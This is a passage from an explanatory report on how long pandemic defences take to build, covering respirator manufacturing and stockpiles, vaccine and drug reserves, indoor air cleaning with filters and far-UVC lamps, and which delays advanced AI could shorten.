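| 29 February 2020 | 50 | | |
| End of March 2020 | | | 35 |
| June 2020 | | | 50 |
| September 2020 | | At least 110 | |
| End of 2020 | | 150 | 95 |

The Chinese figures come from two Xinhua reports, *China's N95 masks daily output tops 1.07m pieces* and *China's daily mask output exceeds 110m units* (both 2020). The sevenfold increase in four weeks started from a low base, because many factories had closed for the New Year holiday at the end of January. For masks of all kinds, output rose twelvefold in February while capacity rose a little over fivefold. Fuller use of existing plants therefore accounts for only a little more than a doubling, and added capacity for the rest.

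3M, the largest American maker of respirators, had spare capacity for emergencies and began using it in January 2020. At the end of March, 3M (2020) said it had doubled its worldwide output. To make more, it had to build new production lines, which it funded with its own money and defence contracts. Its American plants took most of the year to go from 22 million respirators a month to 95 million.

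The main bottleneck was meltblown fabric, the filtering layer of a respirator. Manufacturers blow molten polypropylene into very fine fibres and give them an electric charge, which helps them catch particles. The United States had 85 production lines for meltblown fabric in 2019, but less than 1% of their capacity went into N95s. Most of the rest went into absorbents, insulation and other filters, and many lines needed alterations before they could make fabric fine enough for a respirator.

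A machine that assembles respirators costs $125,000 to $300,000 and makes 25 to 50 a minute. Fewer than 100 of them, costing under $30 million, could make 100 million respirators a month if they never stopped. A new line for making meltblown, the filter fabric, can cost up to $10 million and takes nine months or more to obtain and start up. Reicofil, the leading German supplier, was receiving nearly 50 requests a day and turned most of them down, because each machine takes at least five to six months to build. These sums are small for a government in a pandemic, but buying the equipment a year earlier would have helped more than paying extra for it in March.

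New companies also had to get their respirators approved. Approval by the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) normally took three months on average, and longer for surgical models. Relaxing the rules increased supply, but 40% of the imported respirators in a NIOSH analysis that August failed the American filtration standard.

### Disposable, reusable or powered

Health workers can also wear an elastomeric respirator, a reusable rubber or silicone mask with replaceable filters. These masks are common in construction and chemical plants. A powered respirator uses a battery-powered fan to blow filtered air into a mask or hood.

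In "The Four Pillars", biosecurity grantmaker Andrew Snyder-Beattie proposes defending against any pathogen, known or unknown, with protective equipment, cleaner and better-sealed buildings, early detection and rapid medical countermeasures. Reusable respirators are central to the proposal. He argues that a pathogen has to enter the body to do harm, and that the lungs are the hardest route to protect. He thinks the first three pillars could provide widespread protection by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion.

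The table compares his figures with official American protection factors and with prices from a 2015 stockpiling study by Baracco and colleagues. The National Academies' *Reusable Elastomeric Respirators in Health Care* (2019) reproduces those prices.

| Type | Official protection factor | Snyder-Beattie's factor | His price | 2015 price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disposable N95 | 10 | 10–100 | $0.50–1 | $0.25–0.65 |
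| Reusable half mask | 10 | 100–1,000 or more | $20–80 | $25–50 |
| Powered respirator | 25–1,000, depending on the type | About 10,000 | $600–2,500 | $500–800 |

His prices are reasonable, but his protection factors are far higher than the official ones. The official factor of 10 means the wearer inhales a tenth of the particles in the surrounding air. Regulators set it cautiously, to allow for people who talk, sweat and move during a shift. To pass a measured fit test, a half mask, including an N95, must reach a factor of 100. His range for reusable masks is therefore plausible for someone with a good seal during a fit test, but too optimistic as an average over a working day.

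One clear technical advantage of reusable masks is their filters, the best of which stop 99.97% of particles. Nearly all the remaining exposure therefore comes from leaks around the face. *Elastomeric Half Mask Respirators*, by Greenawald, Haas and D'Alessandro, describes a hospital simulation in which 92% of people passed their first fit test with a reusable mask, compared with 89% for an N95. The difference is small, and the paper claims only that reusable masks protect at least as well as N95s.

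Snyder-Beattie also points out that if two people both wear masks with a factor of 100, and the masks filter air in both directions, the combined factor is 10,000. Many reusable masks release exhaled air through an unfiltered valve, although manufacturers have introduced models without one. Time spent unmasked matters more than either number. If people are masked for a fraction *w* of their exposure and the combined factor is *F*, the share of transmission that remains is

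*(1 − w) + w/F*.

If people wear masks for 90% of their exposure, about 11% of it remains when *F* is 100 and 10% when *F* is 10,000. Either reduction would stop a disease in which each case infects three others, but not one in which each case infects 15. He assumes that people would wear the equipment properly if infection meant certain death, and that they would have safe places to eat and sleep.

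Reusable masks are harder to use well than N95s. Fitting and training take 10 to 15 minutes longer, and wearers must clean the mask after use. In one survey of hospital workers, only 52% always disinfected theirs as the hospital required. The masks also make speech harder to understand. But hospital workers can keep the same filters for a year, and one hospital system found that reusable masks cost a tenth as much per month as disposables.

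Powered respirators are a poor choice for a large stockpile. Baracco and colleagues estimated that health workers serving a million people would need only 2,653 of them in a severe pandemic, but that stockpiling them would cost about $18 million a year. At the stated prices, the devices account for less than half a million dollars of that, and accessories and storage make up the rest. An equivalent stock of reusable half masks would cost $74,000 to $127,000 a year, and disposables would cost $512,000 to $1 million.

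### One reusable respirator for every essential worker

Snyder-Beattie cites estimates that 12 to 45 million people in the United States would have to keep working outside their homes to maintain power, water, food and hospitals. He proposes a stock of 30 million respirators for less than $500 million, or under $17 each. Greenawald and colleagues cite a manufacturer's price of $18.75, so a bulk order could come close to that. At $25 to $50 each, the stock would cost $750 million to $1.5 billion. A spare set of filters for each respirator would add about $225 million.

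Storage is cheap, at about 47 cents per reusable mask per year in the 2015 study, or $14 million a year for 30 million masks. The study's prices for rent, utilities and staff imply that the masks would need about 73,000 square metres of floor space, roughly ten football pitches. Giving the same 30 million workers a new N95 every day for six months would take 5.4 billion respirators, which would cost about $180 million a year to store. Making that many would take three years at the late-2020 rate of American production.

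The time it would take to make the reusable masks depends on their manufacturers' spare output. Few public figures exist for this, so the table shows three assumed values. In the last column, output grows steadily over ten months to 4.3 times its starting level, as 3M's N95 output did in 2020, and then stays there.

| Spare output at the start | Time to 30 million at that rate | Time with an expansion |
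|---|---|---|
| 250,000 a month | 10 years | 32 months |
| 500,000 a month | 5 years | 18 months |
| 1 million a month | 2.5 years | 11 months |

A programme that began in January 2027 would meet his deadline only in the last row, and only if it expanded production immediately. For comparison, the Strategic National Stockpile held no reusable respirators at the start of the pandemic, and in February 2021 it asked manufacturers for 375,000, or one for every 48 American health workers.

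Snyder-Beattie wants workers to have a respirator within 24 hours of an emergency. Central warehouses could hardly supply 30 million people that quickly, so most masks would have to be in workplaces already. Fit testing would take longer than delivery. If each person needs half an hour, 10,000 testers working eight hours a day would take more than six months. The government could waive the tests, as it did temporarily in 2020, but then some people would wear masks that leak without knowing it. It would be safer to test workers when they receive their masks, years before they need them.

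### Vaccines in storage

Smallpox vaccine shows how quickly a government can fill a stockpile when it knows which disease to prepare for. The last natural case was in 1977, and by 2001 the United States had only about 15 million doses. After the attacks that autumn, the government ordered 155 million doses of a new vaccine for $428 million. Researchers also found that the old vaccine still worked when diluted fivefold. Within about two years the country had enough for everyone. The vaccine also keeps well. Doses frozen in the 1950s still worked in volunteers half a century later.

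Two years is a fast build time, but developers had the unusual advantage that smallpox vaccine had already eradicated the disease, so they didn't have to find a target or prove that the method worked. The vaccine's main weakness is safety. It contains a live virus, which can be dangerous to people with eczema or weak immune systems, and it causes heart inflammation in about one in 175 people getting a smallpox vaccine for the first time.

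The United States therefore also bought a safer vaccine, now called Jynneos, which has a much shorter shelf life. The stockpile once contained about 20 million doses, but nearly all of them expired while officials waited for a freeze-dried version that would last longer. When mpox, a relative of smallpox, began spreading internationally in May 2022, only about 2,400 usable doses were in the country. The government owned more in Denmark, but much of it had not yet been put into vials. By August, vaccinators were splitting each dose into five.

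The global Ebola stockpile is much smaller. WHO, Unicef and two humanitarian organisations set it up in January 2021 with 6,890 doses of Ervebo and expected to need two to three years to reach 500,000. The managers aim to decide on a request within two days and deliver within seven. The arrangement worked well in September 2025, when the DRC declared an outbreak of the Zaire virus in Kasai province and began vaccinating people ten days later, starting with doses already in Kinshasa. The stockpile had no vaccine made specifically for the virus behind the next year's epidemic.

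CEPI's reserve of Rift Valley fever vaccine is for efficacy trials, because no vaccine against the disease is licensed for people. Mosquitoes spread it among livestock and sometimes to people, usually after heavy rain. Outbreaks are years apart, so investigators can't plan a trial for a particular season. With experimental doses in storage, they could start one when the next outbreak comes. Such a reserve needs only thousands of doses, but it also needs a protocol and a trial team, as the outbreaks in Uganda showed.

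### Medicines, and what to store against an unknown pathogen

The largest antiviral stockpiles are for influenza. Britain spent £424 million on oseltamivir (Tamiflu) in the years around the 2009 pandemic. In 2014, a review of the trials by Tom Jefferson and colleagues found that the drug shortened adults' symptoms by less than a day, and found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital. Other researchers found fewer deaths among hospital patients who took such drugs early, but their studies were not randomised. The stockpile's main purpose is to prevent deaths, which is difficult to test because few people die in trials during ordinary flu seasons.

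Tecovirimat, a smallpox drug, is a more discouraging example. Because nobody has smallpox, the FDA approved it in 2018 based on animal studies and safety tests in healthy people, and the United States stockpiled more than a million courses. The mpox epidemics let researchers test it in people infected with a related virus. In a randomised trial in the DRC, it did not make patients' sores heal faster. It might still work against smallpox, particularly if patients took it early, but the trial weakens the case for relying on it.

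For a pathogen nobody has seen, respirators are the safest thing to buy, because their filters catch particles by size and shape, whatever organism they contain. Oxygen equipment, syringes and gloves are also useful in most epidemics. Some ordinary medicines may help too, but even if they are in stock, doctors may need time to learn whether to give them. Dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that hospitals already had, cut deaths among COVID-19 patients on ventilators by about a third. It took a three-month trial to show this, and doctors had reason to doubt it beforehand because steroids may do harm in influenza.

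Nobody can stockpile a vaccine, antibody treatment or diagnostic test that is specific to an unknown pathogen. Governments can stockpile vaccines against its likely relatives, as several do for H5 bird flu, but the match may be poor. They can also stockpile vials, lipids and enzymes, which would shorten manufacturing but not trials. Respirators and the air-cleaning equipment described in the next section can protect people during the months it takes to test and manufacture vaccines and treatments.

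### Why stockpiles run down

Disposable respirators typically have a shelf life of five years, according to Safety+Health's *NIOSH provides tips on maintaining respirator stockpiles*. Greenawald, Moore and colleagues (2021), in *Developing a methodology to collect empirical data that informs policy and practices*, counted about 53 million respirators in 20 American stockpiles and found that 69% had been stored for five to ten years. Four of the ten warehouses they visited neither controlled nor monitored temperature and humidity.

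Old stock is often still good. In a NIOSH study from March 2020, 98% of stored N95s passed the filtration test. Robbe Lyon and colleagues reported in 2006 that when the FDA tested 122 drugs for the US military, 88% of the batches were good for at least a year past their labelled expiry dates, and the average extension was five and a half years. Testing costs far less than replacement, but the stock must still be replaced eventually.

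Stockpiles tend to need funding after the last emergency has faded from memory. Reusable masks for 30 million workers, replaced every ten years, would cost about $90 million to $165 million a year, including storage. The Trump administration's 2026 budget request included $750 million for the whole Strategic National Stockpile, $215 million less than the year before, according to Think Global Health, a publication of the Council on Foreign Relations. It also proposed cutting BARDA by $361 million, to $654 million, and Project BioShield, which buys countermeasures for the stockpile, by $95 million, to $725 million. Congress sets the final amounts, but the proposed cuts would have reduced the three programs' combined funding by nearly a quarter.

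Planning can also lapse. Experts from several agencies used to review the stockpile each year and recommend purchases. The reviews stopped during a reorganisation, so officials relied on old ones for the 2020 to 2022 financial years, according to HSToday's summary of GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2022), an audit for Congress. *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned To Respond Effectively*, a report by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), urged officials to revive the reviews and seek more funding. In July 2024, a year before the proposed cut, the inspector general's office marked both recommendations as implemented.

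Manufacturers have the same problem when demand disappears. Prestige Ameritech, a Texas company, expanded for the 2009 pandemic without guaranteed orders and got into financial difficulty when the pandemic ended. Manufacturers struggled again after 2020. *One Year Later* (Stubblefield, 2021) describes how up to 20 new American companies won approval to make respirators, but hospitals preferred familiar brands and the government restricted exports until the end of June 2021. Many of the new companies could not sell what they made.

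Using the stored goods every day would solve much of this. A distributor can hold a hospital's emergency supply and sell the oldest items first, so that nothing expires. For N95s, however, routine use is too low to rotate a large enough stockpile. Before the pandemic, American health care used at most 42 million a year, so it could use up about 210 million within a five-year shelf life, far short of the nearly 2 billion that a severe pandemic might require. Reusable masks avoid this limit if hospitals adopt them for routine work, since staff would already have fitted masks and know how to clean them. Ebola vaccine is also being rotated. In December 2024, Sierra Leone started vaccinating health workers with doses from the global stockpile when there was no outbreak.

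Government rules also influence what is stockpiled. Project BioShield can spend its main fund only on countermeasures against threats that the Department of Homeland Security has formally listed. The list assures drug companies that the government wants a product with no other buyers, but restricting the fund to listed threats prevents it from preparing for unknown ones. *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats*, a rebuilding.tech paper by two staff members of the non-profit Blueprint Biosecurity, proposes removing that restriction, funding better respirators and paying to keep factories ready.

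## How long would it take to make indoor air safer?

Respirators protect people only while they wear them, but cleaner indoor air protects everyone in a room, including people who don't know an outbreak has begun. Like respirator filters, room filters work against pathogens nobody has identified. Germicidal light does too, because it damages the proteins and genetic material that every virus and bacterium needs.

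Making indoor air safer helps only if the pathogen spreads through the air. Infected people release tiny droplets when they breathe and talk, and in a closed room some of these float for hours. *Air safety to combat global catastrophic biorisks*, a report since replaced by a newer version, puts the indoor share of COVID-19 transmission at more than 90%. Nearly all of the lead time would go to making equipment and installing it in a great many rooms.

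### How to clean the air in a room

Ventilation replaces indoor air with outdoor air. Engineers measure it in air changes per hour, the volume of air supplied in an hour divided by the volume of the room. American guidelines amount to about one or two air changes an hour in homes and offices, and many buildings get less. The California Department of Public Health's *Interim Guidance for Ventilation Filtration and Air Quality in Indoor Environments* recommends at least five to prevent respiratory infections, in line with federal advice. Reaching five with outdoor air alone is expensive, because the building has to heat or cool all that air.

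Filtration cleans the air already in the room. According to the Harvard Healthy Buildings Program's *Portable Air Cleaners* (2024), a filter rated MERV-13 removes at least half of the particles between 0.3 and 1 micrometre across in a single pass, while a HEPA filter removes 99.97% of particles as small as 0.3 micrometres. A MERV-13 unit can still supply more clean air than a HEPA unit if it moves enough air. At 1,000 cubic metres an hour, it supplies at least 500 of clean air, more than a HEPA unit that moves 400. Dividing the hourly supply of clean air by the room's volume gives equivalent air changes per hour, or eACH, a measure that can be used to compare filters, lamps and ventilation.

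Germicidal lamps stop airborne microbes from reproducing but do not remove them from the air. Older lamps emit ultraviolet light at 254 nanometres, which can burn skin and eyes, so installers confine the beam to the upper part of the room and rely on air currents to carry microbes into it. Far-UVC lamps can shine on the whole room while people are in it. They emit mainly at 222 nanometres, and proteins absorb this light so strongly that very little gets through the dead outer layer of the skin.

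Glycol vapour disinfects air chemically. A dispenser releases a small amount of a compound such as triethylene glycol, which condenses on airborne droplets and inactivates the microbes in them. In experiments in the 1940s, the vapour protected mice from airborne influenza. A few machines could treat a large hall within minutes, which would be useful in an emergency. But everyone in the hall would inhale the chemical, and although these glycols have low toxicity, stage workers exposed to theatrical fog have reported irritated airways. Blueprint Biosecurity is evaluating three glycols, according to Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled reference site. Glycol vapour is the least certain of these options because it lacks modern trials in people.

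### Infection risk in one classroom

The Wells-Riley model estimates the chance that someone sharing a room with an infectious person catches the disease:

*P = 1 − e^(−Iqpt/Q)*.

Here *I* is the number of infectious people, *q* the infectious doses each of them releases per hour, *p* the air each person breathes per hour, *t* the time in hours and *Q* the clean air supplied per hour. One dose, called a quantum, is the amount that would infect 63% of the people who inhaled it.

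Suppose a classroom of 200 cubic metres holds one infectious pupil and 24 others for five hours. The infectious pupil releases 30 quanta an hour, and each of the others breathes half a cubic metre of air an hour.

| Total air changes per hour | Risk for each pupil | Expected infections |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 22% | 5.3 |
| 5 | 7% | 1.7 |
| 10 | 4% | 0.9 |
| 20 | 2% | 0.4 |

Going from 1.5 to five air changes per hour prevents between three and four infections. Going from five to 20 takes more than four times as much added clean air and prevents about one more infection. The cheapest way to protect a school is therefore to improve every poorly ventilated classroom moderately before making a few excellent.

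The model somewhat overstates the benefit of the equipment, because droplets also settle and viruses lose their infectivity with time. If these effects equal one extra air change per hour both before and after the improvement, going from 1.5 to five air changes per hour cuts the risk from 14% to 6%. The model also assumes that the air mixes evenly, but two pupils talking face to face inhale each other's breath before any machine has cleaned it. Researchers usually estimate *q* by working backwards from past outbreaks, where it varies enormously from person to person.

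### Treating only some rooms

If each case would infect *R* others, a share *f* of transmission happens in treated rooms, and treatment prevents a fraction *r* of it, then each case infects

*R × (1 − f × r)*

others. The improvement from 1.5 air changes to five prevents about 67% of infections in the classroom. For a disease in which each case would otherwise infect three people, the result depends on how many rooms have the equipment:

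| Share of transmission in treated rooms | New infections per case, 67% prevented | New infections per case, 90% prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 75% | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Moderate improvements to half of the relevant rooms would slow this epidemic a great deal but not stop it. If each case infects three others and each round of infection takes five days, 1,000 cases would lead to 729,000 new ones in the sixth round, after 30 days. If the improvements cut this to two infections per case, the sixth round would have 64,000. The same improvements would just about stop the growth of a disease that spreads half as easily.

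*Air safety to combat global catastrophic biorisks* estimates that mass deployment of ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light would reduce transmission of a pathogen as contagious as measles by 68%. A case that would otherwise infect 15 people would still infect almost five.

### What lamps do to microbes in real rooms

*Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber* (Eadie, Hiwar and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of five far-UVC ceiling lamps in a 32-cubic-metre room with three air changes an hour. The researchers released *Staphylococcus aureus* bacteria continuously and switched on the lamps once the concentration was steady. The number of live bacteria in the air fell by 92% at a brightness close to the international exposure limit, and by 98.4% at a higher setting that was still within the American limit for skin.

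To convert such a reduction into air changes, note that the steady concentration is inversely proportional to the total rate of removal. If ventilation provides *A* air changes and the lamps cut the concentration by a fraction *r*, they add

*A × r / (1 − r)*

equivalent air changes. That gives about 35 for the lower setting and 184 for the higher. A portable air cleaner in the same room would provide between six and 16. Eadie and colleagues chose a bacterium that is harder to inactivate than influenza or coronaviruses, so these figures may be too low for those viruses. On the other hand, their chamber was small and its air mixed well.

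The first measurement of far-UVC's effect on airborne virus in a working room came from an animal facility. Laboratory mice often carry murine norovirus, which is harmless to people, and staff release a lot of it when they empty dirty cages. In *222 nm far-UVC light markedly reduces the level of infectious airborne virus*, Buonanno, Kleiman and colleagues (2024) ran four ceiling lamps in alternate weeks for four months while staff worked as usual. Air samples contained 99.8% less infectious virus when the lamps were on than when they were off.

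That reduction is suspiciously large. The room already had 36 air changes an hour, so the formula implies that the lamps added the equivalent of another 14,800. Buonanno and colleagues think 1,480 to 2,960 is more realistic because the air mixed poorly, but even that is far more than their bench tests predict for the amount of light they measured. The virus may be more vulnerable in a real room than in the test apparatus, or the sampler may have drawn in air that had spent unusually long under the lamps. The experiment is therefore good evidence that far-UVC works in an occupied room, but it doesn't reliably show how large the effect is.

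AIHA's *Study Finds Portable Air Cleaners Effective at Reducing Exposure* (2021) describes a US government experiment that simulated a meeting with an infected participant. Placing HEPA air cleaners near that participant reduced the others' exposure to droplets by up to 65%.

### Trials that counted infections

Less virus in the air should mean fewer infections, but trials in people have been much less encouraging than the experiments in rooms. In the early 1940s, William Wells and colleagues found less measles among children in classrooms with upper-room lamps. A later trial of the lamps in rural New York schools found little benefit, possibly because the children also infected one another on crowded school buses.

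Animal studies give clearer results because investigators can control all the air the animals breathe. Rod Escombe and colleagues piped air from a tuberculosis ward to guinea pigs, and 35% became infected without ultraviolet light, compared with 9.5% with upper-room lamps on. A South African team is now running a similar study of far-UVC, with a grant of about $750,000 from Good Ventures. In Complex Systems' *The economics of putting germicidal light in every room*, Vivian Belenky, chief scientist of the lamp maker Aerolamp, put the preliminary reduction at 90%. Her company sells the lamps, and the full results will need independent scrutiny, but the figure is encouraging because tuberculosis is harder to inactivate with far-UVC than most respiratory viruses.

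Most of the recent human trials have taken place in care homes, because residents mix little with the outside world and often fall seriously ill. *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* reports a randomised Australian trial of upper-room UV lamps in common areas, with 596 infections in total. Each zone averaged 3.81 infections per six-week cycle with the lamps on and 4.17 with them off, according to ASCP's *Germicidal UV Lights In Common Areas Of Long-Term Elder Care Facilities* (2025). Chance could easily explain that difference. A secondary analysis that pooled the whole study period found a statistically significant 12.2% reduction in infections.

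*How ultraviolet light could reduce respiratory infection in aged care* (Shoubridge and Rogers, 2026) emphasises the second result. Michael Klompas, a Harvard researcher quoted in Facilities Dive, concludes that the data on air cleaning so far show only a limited effect on infections. Klompas's reading is safer, because the investigators chose the first analysis as the main test and decided on the pooled one afterwards. An effect of around 10% is still plausible, since the lamps did nothing in bedrooms, where staff also come into close contact with residents.

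The largest trial of portable HEPA filters found no effect. The University of Bristol's *Portable air filters don't cut infection rates in care homes*, published in July 2026, reports on the trial, which involved 91 English care homes and 1,158 participating residents. Staff in 47 of the homes ran filters in communal areas and up to 16 bedrooms for one winter. Residents of those homes had as many respiratory infections, antibiotic prescriptions and hospital stays as residents of the others.

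Critics told CIDRAP, in *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?*, that the filters were too small and often switched off. Staff mostly used the quietest setting, and the investigators counted a home as compliant if its filters ran at least 20% of the time. Joseph Allen and Linsey Marr, who study indoor air, each calculated that the filters provided only one or two air changes an hour. In a room that already has 1.5 air changes an hour, adding another 1.5 for a fifth of the time reduces average exposure by 10%. Trial leader Alastair Hay replied that the study shows what filters achieve in the difficult conditions of real care homes.

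The trial is strong evidence against simply giving busy staff small, noisy filters. It provides little evidence about larger or quieter equipment, and nobody measured whether the filters cleaned the air.

Far-UVC has not yet had a comparable test. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 Danish homes, but only two had lamps, one only in common rooms and the other also in bedrooms. With so few homes and no randomisation, ordinary differences between homes could explain almost any result. *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)* (Nix, Meeker and colleagues, 2024) sets out the plan for a randomised Canadian trial, whose results do not seem to have appeared by October 2026. A French trial of ultraviolet devices with about 1,200 participants was due to end in June 2026, according to DecenTrialz's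 *Efficacy of Ultraviolet Germicidal Irradiation Devices to Reduce Respiratory Infections*.

### Skin, eyes and ozone

Short-term studies of far-UVC are reassuring. *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics*, a 2025 review, cites many that found no acute side effects on skin or eyes. Eyes are the greater concern because they have no dead outer layer. Japanese researchers have followed people for a year and are preparing three-year results, but nobody has decades of data. Official exposure limits also differ widely. The international guideline allows 23 millijoules per square centimetre over eight hours, while the American one allows 478 for skin.

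Far-UVC also turns some of the oxygen in the air into ozone, which irritates the lungs and reacts with fumes from cleaning products to form fine particles. Buonanno and colleagues detected no increase in ozone, but they point out that 36 air changes an hour would have removed it. Hosseini Narouei, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of germicidal far-UVC on ozone and particulate matter*, ran their tests in a conference room with 1.3 air changes an hour, much closer to an ordinary office. Other measured increases range from a few parts per billion to tens of parts per billion in small, barely ventilated rooms. Such an increase would be a minor harm compared with a deadly pandemic, but it is harder to accept if the lamps run in every office for decades, so buildings that install them should also have adequate ventilation.

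### How long lamps would take

Aerolamp charges about $500 for a lamp that covers roughly 250 square feet, or 23 square metres, and professional installation costs about as much again. American commercial buildings have about 97 billion square feet of floor space. Covering a tenth of it would take 39 million lamps and cost $39 billion. Belenky guesses that the whole world buys somewhere between a few hundred and a couple of thousand lamps a year. Starting from 2,000, the time to make 39 million depends almost entirely on how fast production grows:

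| Growth in annual output | Time to 39 million lamps |
|---|---|
| None | 19,500 years |
| Doubles every year | 14 years |
| Triples every year | 9.5 years |
| Rises tenfold every year | 5 years |

A single Japanese company makes the emitters Aerolamp considers best, and making them requires hydrogen fluoride, a dangerous gas. Both obstacles can be overcome, and a large guaranteed order would justify new factories. The lamps last at least 10,000 hours, or about five years of office use, so a country would have to keep buying replacements.

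Finding enough electricians would be less of a problem. If each lamp takes two hours to install, installing 39 million lamps would take about 43,000 people working for a year, or roughly 6% of American electricians.

Without a government programme, how quickly indoor air becomes safer depends on when owners renovate their buildings. Ventilation standards are voluntary unless a state or city writes them into its building code, as *Proposed Non-infectious Air Delivery Rates* (2022) explains. ASHRAE, the American society of heating and ventilation engineers, published a standard for controlling airborne infection in 2023, but Belenky told Complex Systems that authorities had not widely adopted it. She expects owners to renovate commercial buildings about every ten years, so even if a code took effect tomorrow, only about 30% of buildings would comply within three years.

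*Air safety to combat global catastrophic biorisks* estimates that upgrading all American commercial buildings would cost about $214 billion, or $54 billion for offices and malls alone. With guaranteed orders, equipping hospitals, care homes, airports and essential workplaces might take two to five years, while ordinary buildings would probably take 10 to 15 years. Both timelines are guesses, because no country has tried to do this.

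### What could be ready in weeks

Filters are much easier to supply quickly. Buildings with ducts can fit MERV-13 filters and run the fans continuously, though ducts are rare outside North America and Australia. Elsewhere, people can buy portable air cleaners or build a Corsi-Rosenthal box, which is a household fan taped to four or five MERV-13 filters. The box takes less than an hour to make and costs roughly $100. If it supplies 800 cubic metres of clean air an hour, it adds four air changes an hour to the classroom above, bringing the total past the recommended five.

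Noise is the main drawback, as the English care homes found. Running the fans at half speed makes them quieter, but the same classroom would then need two boxes. Putting two in each of roughly three million American classrooms would take 6 million fans and at least 24 million filters. Many of these filters use the same kind of charged fibre as N95s, so in a pandemic schools could compete with respirator factories for material. A stockpile of filters would help, and it would take up less space if the boxes were assembled only when needed.

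*Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, a RAND study (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025), proposes the more limited goal of stockpiling enough equipment to add 2.5 equivalent air changes in every vital workplace, along with reusable respirators for the workers, to protect against a fast-spreading lethal pathogen. In the classroom, 2.5 more air changes would reduce the risk from 22% to 9%. The proposal assumes that officials act quickly and nearly everyone cooperates.

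Lamps and filters cost about the same in a small room. The comparison below comes from Kaufman, in *Contra Binder on far-UVC and filtration*, and shows the cost over five years of each equivalent air change:

| Equipment | Room of 30 m² | Room of 240 m² |
|---|---|---|
| Aerolamp | $53 | $230 |
| Best commercial filter, full speed | $53 | $848 |
| Best commercial filter, half speed | $106 | $1,696 |
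| Corsi-Rosenthal box, full speed | $95 | $1,520 |

A lamp cleans more air in a large room because its light travels further, while a filter cleans the same amount in a room of any size. Damon Binder, who had argued that filters were cheaper, added the Aerolamp to his analysis after reading Kaufman's. But these figures are modelled, and the lamp's performance depends on the microbe. In the smaller room, Kaufman's software gave a median of 11.6 air changes across 25 viruses and bacteria, with a range from less than 0.5 to 44. Filters are therefore the more predictable choice against an unknown pathogen.

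### Passive defences or vaccines

*Focus on broad (and passive) defense technologies for biosecurity*, an essay by a former far-UVC researcher, argues for giving such defences more weight relative to vaccines. In the worst outbreaks a vaccine may come too late, and people forget to wear respirators or wear them badly. Lamps and filters could slow an outbreak before anyone noticed it. A building's owner can also protect hundreds of people with one decision, whereas each of them would have to agree to be vaccinated. The National Academies' *Management of Indoor Air and Airborne Pathogens* (2023) also reports that automatic controls are easier to implement than changes in behaviour.

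The essay also gives arguments against its own position. No law of physics prevents developers from making a vaccine in a day, and vaccines for whole virus families might work against many unknown threats. A vaccine also protects people wherever they go, while equipment in workplaces and schools doesn't protect them at home, where families share air for hours and often touch the same things. If 30% of transmission happens at home and each case would otherwise infect three people, transmission elsewhere would have to fall by about 95% to stop the epidemic.

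Nobody has shown that cleaner air can stop an epidemic in a city, and the care home trials give reason to doubt that modest equipment would. A city-wide trial would be the most direct test, because investigators learn little from treating one office or school if people catch the disease elsewhere. Cleaner air could still be valuable if it only slowed an outbreak, which vaccines can't do in the first weeks. The two defences protect people at different times, so the argument is mainly about how to divide a budget that now goes largely to medicines and vaccines. According to rebuilding.tech, the US government's advanced research portfolio doesn't include air filtration, far-UVC or glycol vapour.

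Private money is scarce too. Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC* explains that a company that paid for a large trial would also be producing evidence for its competitors' lamps. Without that evidence, health agencies are reluctant to recommend the lamps, few people buy them, and prices stay high. Governments or philanthropists could break this cycle by paying for trials and placing early orders. Filters are easier to get into ordinary buildings because they also remove smoke, dust and pollen, which gives owners a reason to buy them when there is no pandemic.

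## Which of these times could advanced AI shorten?

AI could shorten some of these lead times a great deal and others hardly at all. Choosing a protein for a vaccine is mostly thinking, and AI may soon do nearly all of it, but a volunteer will still take two or three weeks to produce antibodies. The defences in the previous sections depend on both kinds of step, as well as on manufacturing and government decisions.

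### Four kinds of delay

| Kind of step | Examples | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking and paperwork | Vaccine design, trial protocols, analysis of sequencing data, regulatory files | Cut weeks to days or hours |
| Biological waiting | Immune responses, infections in a trial, safety follow-up | Reduce the number of waits, but not the length of each |
| Physical production | Vaccine batches, respirators, lamps, factories | Save a little now, and much more if capable robots become plentiful |
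| Human decisions | Budgets, approvals, sample-sharing agreements | Provide better information, though people still have to agree |

The evidence that AI could shorten these times is strongest for thinking and paperwork. SecureBio's AI models cut the human work of reviewing wastewater sequences by about 80%, but a sample still takes four to seven days to reach review.

AI can help researchers choose better experiments and so need fewer of them, but it can't make antibodies appear sooner. Suppose a vaccine needs six rounds of mouse experiments, each taking eight weeks plus four weeks of analysis and planning. The work takes 72 weeks. If AI does the analysis and planning instantly, it still takes 48 weeks. If better predictions also reduce the six rounds to two, it takes 16.

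Efforts to speed up physical production with AI have so far yielded more plans than results. CEPI is exploring AI for small, automated mRNA plants that could work near an outbreak, according to the Belfer Center. Pharma Manufacturing's *AI seen as key to success of CEPI’s regional vaccine manufacturing strategy* reports that CEPI wants to equip regional manufacturers with AI so that their countries can respond quickly. An early benefit might be fewer ruined batches. Software that guided inexperienced workers could have saved some of the doses ruined at Emergent's Baltimore plant, although inspectors had already told the company about many of its faults. Even a well-run plant has to wait two weeks for the usual test for bacterial growth, unless regulators accept a faster one.

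AI can quickly draft an agreement on sharing virus samples, but the governments concerned still have to accept its terms. Lack of money also causes many delays. The American mask stockpile stayed low after 2009 because nobody paid to refill it, and better analysis would not have provided the money.

### How much of the 326 days AI could have saved

In 1967, the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that they can share. The rest limits the whole. If a fraction *p* of a job can go *s* times faster, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

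*1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]*.

If half of a job can't go any faster, making the other half instantaneous only doubles the overall speed.

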